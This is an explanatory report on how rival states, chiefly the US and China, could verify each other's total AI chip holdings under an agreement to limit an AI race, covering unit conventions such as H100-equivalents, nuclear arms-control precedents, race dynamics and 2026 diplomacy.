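# Verifying Total AI Compute in Agreements to Limit an AI Race

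## What a compute stock is and what an agreement would verify

A compute stock is the total computing power of all the AI chips that a state or its companies hold on a given date. Some researchers have proposed that rival states, especially the United States and China, could slow an AI race by limiting these totals. Under such an agreement, each state would declare what chips it has and where they are, and the other would check the declaration. No state has publicly entered such an agreement, so descriptions of how one would work come from proposals, and evidence on whether it could work comes from related fields such as export controls and nuclear arms control.

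### Chips, data centers and models

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, mostly simple multiplications and additions that can run at the same time in huge numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei sells a line called Ascend. Because one chip does little by itself, AI companies install thousands of them in data centers, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and the fast links that let many chips work on one job.

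To train a model, a company uses chips to process a very large collection of text, images or other data. After each step, the training software adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, so that the model's next output comes a little closer to the desired one. The weights at the end of the run are the finished model. Running that model, for example to answer a question put to a chatbot, is called inference. The weights are an ordinary computer file, so anyone who has a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Much of the case for verifying hardware starts from the fact that chips cannot be copied this way. A factory has to make each one, and each one needs a physical location and power.

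Compute means computing power. It is measured in operations per second for hardware and in total operations for a job. Ten thousand chips working for ten days perform roughly as many operations as one thousand chips working for a hundred days. A compute stock is a rate, so it indicates how much work a country's chips could do in a given time. A count of the chips does not show whether they are training a new model, serving customers or standing idle.

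### Adding up a country's chips

Chips differ widely in speed, so a simple count would mislead. Analysts therefore convert each type into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of operations on 8-bit numbers by that of one Nvidia H100. A country with 100,000 H100s and 100,000 chips half as fast would have a stock of 150,000 H100-equivalents.

Production and imports add chips to the stock, and retirement, exports and destruction remove them. A party that knows last year's stock and can track these flows can calculate this year's.

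A chip may be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by customers in a third, so it could be counted in any of three national totals. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms, which counts the US side by location and the Chinese side by access. Using both measures is reasonable in a forecast of what each side can do, but the two sides of a treaty would need a single rule, and the choice of rule would change the totals.

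### Misuse, loss of control and racing

An agreement on AI can aim to do one or more of three things, which are to prevent misuse, prevent loss of control, and limit a race. Misuse means that people use AI to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the direction of the people responsible for it. In a race, rivals speed up because they fear that the others will. The aims overlap. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists loss of control and misuse among the serious risks of AI and argues that a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives, can make such risks more acute.

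Rules against misuse or loss of control usually apply to a particular model. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gave the example of a rule that training must stop if a large model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level on an objective benchmark. A limit on racing instead applies to the resources each side controls, whatever models it makes with them. Verifying total compute serves the aim of limiting a race, which is the subject from here on.

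Arms control specialists would judge such a limit by its effect on strategic stability, which they often divide into two parts. Arms-race stability exists when neither side expects to gain by adding weapons, and crisis stability exists when neither side expects to gain by attacking first, even at a tense moment. Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states may want to control weapons that could provoke a costly arms race or create perverse incentives for a first strike. One of their examples, the anti-ballistic missile system, can do both. It pushes the other side to build more missiles so that some get through, and in a crisis it rewards its owner for shooting first, because it then has to stop only the missiles that survive. With AI, the arms race would consist of each side buying ever more chips because its rival is buying them, and the first strike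 would be an attack or an act of sabotage against the data centers of a rival who seemed about to pull decisively ahead.

Diplomats have lately used "strategic stability" more loosely. President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), but the phrase commits neither government to limit anything. The consultancy The Asia Group noted in *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) that the White House had adopted Xi's phrase. In that usage the term covers the whole relationship. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Taiwan bears directly on it.

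### Verification, trust and enforcement

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A party that cannot check has to rely on trust. Verification provides evidence for enforcement, which is how governments respond to a violation, whether through sanctions, withdrawal from the agreement, or a build-up in return.

Baker reasoned that rivals need verification because, when checks are weak, a state has less to fear from cheating, has more reason to cheat before a rival does, and is less likely to be stopped if it cheats. He noted that this argument assumes the parties can see that the checks are weak and that their incentives resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

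No court can compel great powers to comply with an agreement, and the usual sanction is to respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre drew on James Morrow's study of law-of-war violations in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The parallel is rough, since buying chips in peacetime is very different from conduct in battle. But responding in kind works only if each side can see what the other is doing.

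Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman observe that the transparency needed to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit. For example, a list of data center addresses could help an adversary choose targets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board raised a similar worry in *Verification of Frontier AI*, that basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. Baker answers that states have accepted similar disclosures before. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the sites of their nuclear energy facilities, and Washington and Moscow even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

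To verify a compute stock, inspectors would need a declaration from the state of what chips it holds and where, which they would confirm by visiting the sites and counting the chips. A chip registry, which lists each chip's identifier, owner and location, would help them track chips that move. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared chips, which is harder because they must suspect that a site exists before they can visit it.

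### How chips entered arms control

In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre distinguished agreements that keep a technology from spreading, agreements that ban a weapon, and arms limitation treaties such as New START between the United States and Russia, which allow a weapon but limit how many each side may have. A limit on compute stocks would be an arms limitation treaty. They thought any agreement on AI would be difficult because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a submarine, and they considered a total ban on its military use unworkable. They named restrictions on computing hardware as one possible way to verify narrower agreements.

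Their reading of history gives reasons for both optimism and doubt about a compute limit. Agreements are easier when few states have to join, and the Cold War treaties needed only two. But arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, and AI chips are hard to describe that way. States gave up chemical weapons far more readily than nuclear ones, although nuclear weapons cause much greater suffering.

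Two 2023 papers turned the general idea into something closer to a procedure. Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring large-scale training through the chips that do it, and Baker asked whether nuclear inspectors had already solved comparable problems. States that renounced nuclear weapons may still need nuclear material for power stations, so they declare the amount and location of all of it. Inspectors then measure the material at the declared sites and compare it with the accounts. AI chips, like nuclear material, have both peaceful and dangerous uses, and an appendix to Baker's paper applies the accounting method to them. It considers three ways of cheating: diverting chips to undeclared locations, running them at undeclared locations, and tampering with chips at known ones.

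The nuclear record partly supports Baker. He found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each of the three types of nuclear agreement he studied (nonproliferation treaties, arms limitation treaties and test bans). However, only a few known attempts at serious cheating tested those systems, and weaker predecessors did worse. Inspections designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite them. Baker concluded that with substantial preparation, including methods for inspecting chips without exposing the data on them, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be reduced to a level that states had managed before.

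Both papers were about rules for training, and neither proposed a ceiling on a country's total. Counting all chips appears there as groundwork, since an inspector who does not know where the chips are cannot tell what they are being used for. Other researchers soon drafted treaties that included compute caps, and by 2025 verification had a literature of its own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose brief drew on a roundtable that included Baker, put the total number of AI chips in use on its list of things that parties could verify. It gave five reasons for starting with compute:

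- Advanced AI needs it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- Large installations are physically conspicuous.
- Chips can be withheld from a user, whereas data and algorithms spread by copying.
- Computing power is measurable.
- The supply is concentrated, with one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

The point about concentration may be weakening. Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon are set to take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, according to TrendForce figures in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), and China has been building a domestic supply chain for advanced chips.

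The Board was less confident about devices built into chips that would report what the chips are computing. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible, at least between rival states. Counting chips is much less demanding because an inspector does not need to know anything about the computation.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Governments have not taken up the idea. When American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about misuse of the technology and the Chinese complained about American restrictions (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, credited years of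 quiet meetings between experts for that agreement (KPBS, 2026, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*).

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to open a dialogue on AI and a channel through which either government could warn the other of a serious incident. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has said who would staff the warning channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes'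 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Another round of the dialogue was due that month, but no public report of a separate session had appeared by early December.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar pointed out in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be...*, and they haven't settled which operations are major or how much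 involvement is enough. The promise would be hard to check in any case, because the evidence lies inside each side's military command, where foreign inspectors are least welcome.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government is publicly known to have proposed a limit on compute. Export controls on chips, the nearest thing to a policy on compute, were missing from both governments' accounts of the September summit, and The Korea Times quoted the US Trade Representative as saying that controls tied to national security were not open to negotiation. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also reportedly said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two statements are hard to reconcile,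 and neither concerns the number of chips. Meanwhile, the United States is trying to deny compute to China. Days before the summit, it pledged with nine partners to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and the Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies.

ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, treats restrictions on AI companies' inputs, including compute, as the most representative proposal for slowing development. It concludes that the United States could probably accept some such restriction on its own and keep its lead, so an agreement with China may not be necessary. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants a mutual deal but expects China to refuse any that puts it permanently in second place. He therefore argues that Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling"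 to bring one about. The objection to permanent second place would apply fully to a treaty that froze the two countries' compute stocks at their present sizes.

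## Why a limit on racing would count all chips instead of one model

An inspector can check a rule about one model, such as Baker's example about cyberattacks, by examining the training run that produces it. A limit on racing can't be checked at a single training run, because a state can pull ahead by training a larger model, running more of the experiments that lead to a better one, or running more copies of a finished model. The same chips can do all of this work, so a state that agreed to limit only one of these uses could move its chips to the others.

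### How chips become an advantage

Developers have found that a model's performance improves smoothly as they increase its size, training data and compute, a pattern they call a scaling law. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that this pattern tends to follow a power law, so each equal percentage cut in a model's errors requires multiplying the inputs by the same factor. Scaling laws are less reliable for any particular skill, which can appear suddenly.

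A large stock of chips also allows many training runs at once. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), one million H100-equivalents could run dozens of trainings on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who holds and uses AI chips, estimates that Anthropic alone was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

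The training run that produces a named model is only the last step in making it. Denain and Wu, who studied the stock-market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, point out that companies first use compute for experiments at various scales, for generating artificial training data, and for models they never release. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to this kind of work. A treaty that limited only final runs would therefore leave out much of the work that produces progress.

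Once a model can do useful work by itself, running more copies of it is like adding staff. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that compute may become convertible into many forms of cognitive labor over the coming decades. Copies could also do AI research, but they would then need chips for their experiments as well as for themselves. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best humans is not worth running, because the chips would achieve more running experiments. A developer has to divide its chips among these uses, and a ceiling on the total limits the combination however the developer divides them.

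### From chips to workers

A rough calculation shows how many AI workers a given stock of chips could support. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could write if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download. The estimate was based on the chips' speed and memory, then corrected against 111 test runs of a closely related model. Dividing the estimated totals by the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 gives an output per chip.

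The example rests on five assumptions:

- The stock is one million H100-equivalents, all of it Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one such chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so this is about 400,000 chips.
- Half the chips run finished models and the rest do research, which is roughly how OpenAI divided its compute in 2025.
- The chips are busy day and night at Epoch AI's estimated speed.
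- Each copy writes 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI allowed for one user.
- A model needs between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in an eight-hour day. This comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which took the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used on software tasks that take a person an hour, and multiplied by eight.

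Suppose the model reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 that it writes. Each chip then writes about 1,800 tokens per second, and 200,000 chips write about 350 million. At 35 tokens per second each, that is 10 million copies working at once. Over 24 hours they write about 30 trillion tokens, which equals the output of between 4 million and 38 million human working days. The answer depends heavily on how much text each copy has to keep in view:

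| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per chip per second | Copies working at once | Human working days done per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 34 million | 13–127 million |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 10 million | 4–38 million |
| 128,000 | 150 | 0.8 million | 0.3–3 million |

Epoch AI treats the lower two rows as typical of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Real figures would probably be lower, since no service keeps every chip busy all the time. The number of tokens in a working day is also very uncertain. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* proposes watching whether this number stays between the low millions and the low tens of millions, and a value of 30 million would cut the middle row to about one million working days. Epoch AI made a similar calculation for the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for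 inference in 2025. Its median estimate was 7 million AI workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It added that these workers could do only the tasks that current models can do, so they would not replace 7 million employees.

Estimates of how many AI workers a stock of chips could run are close to guesswork, but this uncertainty matters less for comparing two states under a treaty. If both run equally good models on similar work, an error in the estimated tokens per working day changes both results by the same factor, so a state with twice the chips could still run twice as many AI workers.

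### Why each side keeps building

In a race, states care about their position relative to each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as U₁ = m₁ − ψm₂, where U₁ is the first state's security, m₁ is its AI capability, m₂ is its rival's capability, and ψ is a positive number that measures how much the rivalry matters. Suppose ψ is 1 and both states have a capability of 10, so each has a security of 0. If the first pauses while the second grows to 15, the first's security falls to −5 and the second's rises to 5. If both grow to 15, each has a security of 0 again, but less assurance that its systems are safe. Under a mutual limit, both would pause and also stay at 0. On this account, states race anyway because defeat by a rival seems more immediate than losing control of AI.

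The formula assumes that each state knows its rival's capability, but in practice each has to estimate it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), uncertainty about the balance of power, along with fear of being overtaken, could set off an intense security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in the same way.

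Poor estimates can feed this process. In a hypothetical case, two states each hold 4 million H100-equivalents, each can estimate the other's stock only to within 50 percent, and each wants to match the highest figure it thinks possible. The first builds up to 6 million. The second estimates its rival's stock at 6 million, allows for 9 million, and builds to that level. After each state takes one more step, the second has about 20 million, five times its starting level, although neither wanted more than parity. If their estimates were good to within 5 percent, the same four steps would end at about 4.9 million.

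During the Cold War, American estimates of Soviet missile strength were too high, and the supposed "missile gap" created political pressure to build more. Sastry and colleagues see a similar danger if states invest heavily in compute without showing what it is for. Lindsay Rand (2023), in *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies*, likewise argues that perceptions of a rival's computing matter almost as much as its real capabilities, because no state can verify the quality of another's AI. She adds that unclear signals can encourage a build-up.

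Counting chips would also give states earlier information about their rivals, because chips arrive before the capabilities they make possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes a game in which AI companies agree to pace their progress, but each sees what the other has achieved only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. The same reasoning could apply to states. Epoch AI assumes that chips take roughly one or two quarters to go from sale to operation, and developers then need more time to do anything useful with them. A state that could see its rival's deliveries would therefore have some months of warning that it would not get by waiting for the rival's next model.

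Accurate counts would not always calm a race. A state that learns it is further behind than it thought may speed up, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that sharing information can intensify a race in some cases. Much of the present build-up also has little to do with fear of a rival state. Epoch AI estimates that customers' token use is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens is growing 3.4-fold, so companies have a strong commercial reason to buy chips whatever China does. Better counts could remove the part of the build-up that comes from worst-case guesses, but slowing the rest would require a limit.

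### Warheads and chips

Limits on nuclear weapons had an advantage that limits on chips may lack. A state with enough warheads to survive a surprise attack and still destroy its attacker gains little from having more. The number it needs can rise, for instance if its rival builds missile defenses, but at any given time there is some level at which a cautious government can stop. Two states at that level can accept a ceiling, and a few hidden warheads would not change the outcome of a war.

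IAPS writes that no company working towards advanced AI has ever had "enough" compute. When algorithms become more efficient, companies train larger models and serve more users instead of buying fewer chips. The formula for a race has no stopping point either, because a state's security rises with every unit of lead. If governments see it that way, the state with fewer chips cannot be sure it has enough, and it would object to a ceiling that kept it behind. Salib expects China to make this objection.

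The evidence for this view comes mostly from companies, though, and a company's desire for revenue is different from a state's need for security. Under the scaling laws, each additional chip adds less to a model's performance than the one before. The value of extra AI workers could also level off once they are waiting for something that chips cannot supply, such as a laboratory test or a new factory. Nobody knows when that would happen, or whether it would be before one side's lead became decisive. Given that uncertainty, the cautious choice for a government is to keep adding chips.

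Unlike a warhead beyond what deterrence requires, an extra chip can also earn money by serving customers. A limit on chips would therefore cost each side more than a limit on warheads did, even if it worked perfectly.

### Concentrated chips and national totals

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raises a serious objection to counting national totals. It estimates that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but argues that this comparison "misidentifies the decisive factor". In its view, the decisive factor is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the best American ones. The largest American training clusters it considered had about 100,000 chips, and China probably had enough to build clusters of that size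 and larger. The paper compares China's position to nuclear deterrence, in which the weaker side does not need parity.

If this is right, there is a sufficient level after all, and two countries with very different totals could be equal where it counts. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 allow a partial test, because they show how much of the world's compute the leading developers actually use:

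| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 amounted to about 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. The five developers would then have used between 38 and 51 percent of the total, and Epoch AI thinks the true share was probably below half. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent. The compute that the five did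 not use went to other developers, people running freely available models, and uses such as recommending posts and advertisements on social media.

These figures support CSIS's description of the present. At the end of 2025, America's total compute was several times what its best-equipped developer could use, so it was a poor guide to the size of the next model. But by the same figures, more than half of the world's compute may lie outside the frontier developers, beyond the reach of a limit on them. Whether that matters depends on how easily the other chips could be moved to one project.

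AI chips can pass from one company's use to another's quite easily. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and all of them except Meta rent some of it out. In 2026 xAI, which Epoch AI now lists as SpaceXAI, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The contract covered about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of the compute xAI had been using and a quarter of what Anthropic had. A government that wanted to concentrate chips in an emergency could presumably arrange similar transfers, although the customers who relied on those chips would lose their service.

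Some chips would be harder to redirect. Cloud companies use part of their own compute to sell access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI may not be able to switch it to research. Epoch AI estimates that its totals for developers change by around 10 to 25 percent depending on how it counts such arrangements. Chips scattered over many sites are also harder to use for a single training run, which works best when fast links connect the chips. But developers are getting better at spreading a run over several data centers, and CSIS notes reports that China already does so.

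The difficulty of spreading a training run across sites matters much less for the other two routes to advantage, AI workers and experiments. In Epoch AI's calculation, a model runs on a single rack of 72 chips, so a state could install its AI workers in as many buildings as it liked. Many experiments are also small enough to run separately. The need for chips to sit together comes from large training runs, and CSIS's argument is mostly about those.

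The largest developers' compute is also growing faster than the total. In an Epoch AI illustration, the two leading developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the world as a whole, and have about 80 percent after five years. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, while the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to another Epoch AI estimate. If this continues, the gap between a country's total compute and what its best developer uses will shrink.

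CSIS expects totals to matter more over time, noting that GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train and that one frontier model may need millions by 2030. A country that gets by today by pooling a modest stock would then have too few, and CSIS concludes that in the long run, "Scale is not just an advantage; it is the game itself." Unlike a secure nuclear deterrent, a stock of chips that is enough now stops being enough as rivals train larger models. For a treaty, the national total is best understood as the most chips any one project could assemble. It does not show how many chips a country has concentrated so far, but a rival needs it to know how many the country could concentrate next.

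### What an outsider can see

Counting chips would be pointless if nobody could see them. Sastry and colleagues compared compute with the other things that go into AI by four properties. Detectability is how easily an outsider can notice that something exists. Excludability is how easily its owner or a government can keep others from using it. Quantifiability is how easily one can measure it, and supply chain concentration is how few producers it depends on. Their ratings are the judgments of researchers who favor governing AI through compute, and they made them in early 2024:

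| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Algorithms are the hardest to monitor because they can exist as a short piece of code or an idea in a researcher's head. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict an encryption algorithm called RSA. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that this difficulty sets all of AI apart from nuclear weapons, which could be counted because they were physical objects. Their argument applies to algorithms but overlooks chips, which are also physical objects that can be counted.

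Training data spread by copying, much as algorithms do. Talent is somewhat more visible, since researchers have employers and publish papers. But the number of researchers is a poor measure of their skill, and governments that respect privacy and freedom of association should not track them closely.

A thief can copy a finished model's weights and run them on relatively few chips, which makes the copy extremely hard to find. Sastry and colleagues give this as a reason for regulating development as well as use. The thief's supply of chips still limits how many copies can run at once.

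Training runs leave more traces than models do because a large run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but they are still hard to identify from outside a data center. Training and inference produce different network traffic. For example, inference constantly exchanges data with customers over the internet, while training usually reads data stored on site. Someone would need access to the network to see this difference, since satellites can't detect it. A ban on large runs would also make them harder to detect. Developers now have good reason to put a large run in a few big data centers, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects a violator to spread it over many sites, using the same techniques that now let separate data centers act as one.

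Chips do best in the comparison, largely because in large numbers they take up a lot of space and power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, according to Sastry and colleagues. The largest AI data centers cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and require a complicated process to get permits and power. An outsider can notice the building and its power supply far more easily than the chips inside, which are small enough to move by truck. Overhead images also can't show whether a building is used for AI, since most large data centers hold ordinary computers. CSIS suggests that China could hide AI clusters at aluminum smelters or other plants that already use a lot of electricity.

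*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers tracking chips more promising than searching for data centers, since inspectors could follow chips from a small number of producers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also finds that splitting AI work among small sites makes methods that search for large sites less effective, while tracking chips from owner to owner could still work.

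Knowing that a chip exists is much easier than knowing what it does. A chip receives very low-level instructions that do not reveal the purpose of the job, and its owner may have good reasons to keep the job private. Epoch AI's estimates for Google are more precise for the total number of chips than for how they are used. Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that Google's own TPU chips amount to between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so the top of the range is about 1.5 times the bottom. For the compute that Google's DeepMind laboratory uses, the top is about 2.5 times the bottom, mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. Outsiders would know less about chips in China than about chips in the United States, where companies publish accounts and journalists report on them.

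A limit on total compute is easier to verify because inspectors would not need to know what the chips are computing. But it would restrict chips that recommend videos as much as chips that train a new model. At the end of 2025, most of the world's AI compute probably went to something other than the leading developers' work, so a cap on all of it would have restricted a great deal of activity that no rival state had reason to fear. Rules aimed at particular uses would avoid this problem, but inspectors would have to examine the computation itself, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board found experts deeply divided about that kind of inspection.

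Chips are easier to observe than any other part of AI development, but that does not make them easy to find when their owner is hiding them. This advantage also depends on AI continuing to need specialized chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that methods focused on AI chips would no longer work if a violator could train a model on a network of thousands of ordinary consumer devices.

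## Counting different chips in one unit

A treaty that limits total compute needs a common unit, because the United States and China own different mixes of chips. The choice of unit affects which country appears to be ahead, and it gives both a reason to buy whatever kind of chip the unit undercounts. Most public estimates use the H100-equivalent.

### How the H100-equivalent works

For a fleet with several types of chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates the total from each type's dense 8-bit rate:

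H100-equivalents = sum over all types of (number of chips × peak rate of that type ÷ peak rate of an H100)

The peak rate is what a chip would achieve if its arithmetic units were never idle. An 8-bit operation works on numbers that are eight binary digits long. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and halving their length usually doubles the rate. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that major developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and their makers often advertise the resulting "sparse" rate, which is typically double the dense one.

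Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the H100's dense rate at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That implies 1,978 trillion at 8 bits. A fleet of three types would convert like this:

| Chip | Number | Peak dense 8-bit rate (trillion per second) | H100e per chip | H100e in total |
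|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 1,978 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 50,000 | about 4,550 | about 2.3 | 115,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 200,000 | 1,500–1,600 (assumed) | 0.76–0.81 | 152,000–162,000 |
| All | 350,000 | | | 367,000–377,000 |

The Ascend figure is the least well supported. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit rate for the 910C, so it assumed about twice the 16-bit rate, which analysts put at 780 to 800 trillion. Whether that assumption holds depends on which 8-bit operations count. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the chip handles 8-bit integers but has no dedicated support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a wider range of values. The paper argues that inference with integers can be about as efficient as with floating-point numbers. Epoch AI accepts either format and uses the 16-bit rate for chips that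 support neither. If a treaty accepted only floating-point numbers and kept the 16-bit fallback, each 910C would fall to about 0.4 H100-equivalents and the whole fleet to about 295,000, a fifth less.

Mixing up dense and sparse rates causes a bigger error. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, at 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which implies 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. Blackwells in Nvidia's large racks are about 10 percent faster, which gives the 2.5 that Epoch AI uses. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* lists the B200 at roughly 10,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, probably a mislabeled sparse figure. With that number, 400,000 Blackwells would count as 2 million H100-equivalents instead of 1 million.

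Published figures for Chinese chips are also inconsistent. Epoch AI counts Cambricon's Siyuan 590 as 0.26 H100-equivalents based on one reported 8-bit rate, but a 16-bit rate reported elsewhere would make it 0.35. Negotiators would therefore need to agree on a list of chip types with a fixed weight for each, and inspectors might have to test sample chips when the maker has published too little data.

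### Other units a treaty could use

The simplest unit is the number of chips, which an inspector can count without a specification sheet. But the total depends on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Epoch AI records 3 million, because Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. A cap on the number of chips would also push each side to replace its chips with the largest available. A country that exchanged 100,000 H100s for 100,000 B200s would more than double its peak computing rate without changing its count.

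US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, which Scher and colleagues also adopt as an alternative way to define an H100-equivalent:

TPP = 2 × trillions of dense multiply-and-add steps per second × number of bits

The factor of 2 accounts for the two operations in each step, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, and the result is the same at 8 bits because the rate doubles when the bit length halves. TPP and H100-equivalents therefore rank most fleets in the same order.

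Neither unit counts a chip's extra speed with numbers shorter than 8 bits. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that Blackwell chips support 4-bit floating-point numbers, while the H200, an H100 with better memory, stops at 8 bits. For a model that works well with 4-bit numbers, one B200, a Blackwell chip, has the peak rate of about 4.5 H100s but counts as 2.3. ChinaTalk reports that developers are training newer models with 4-bit numbers. A cap in either unit would therefore favor chips that are good at 4-bit computation.

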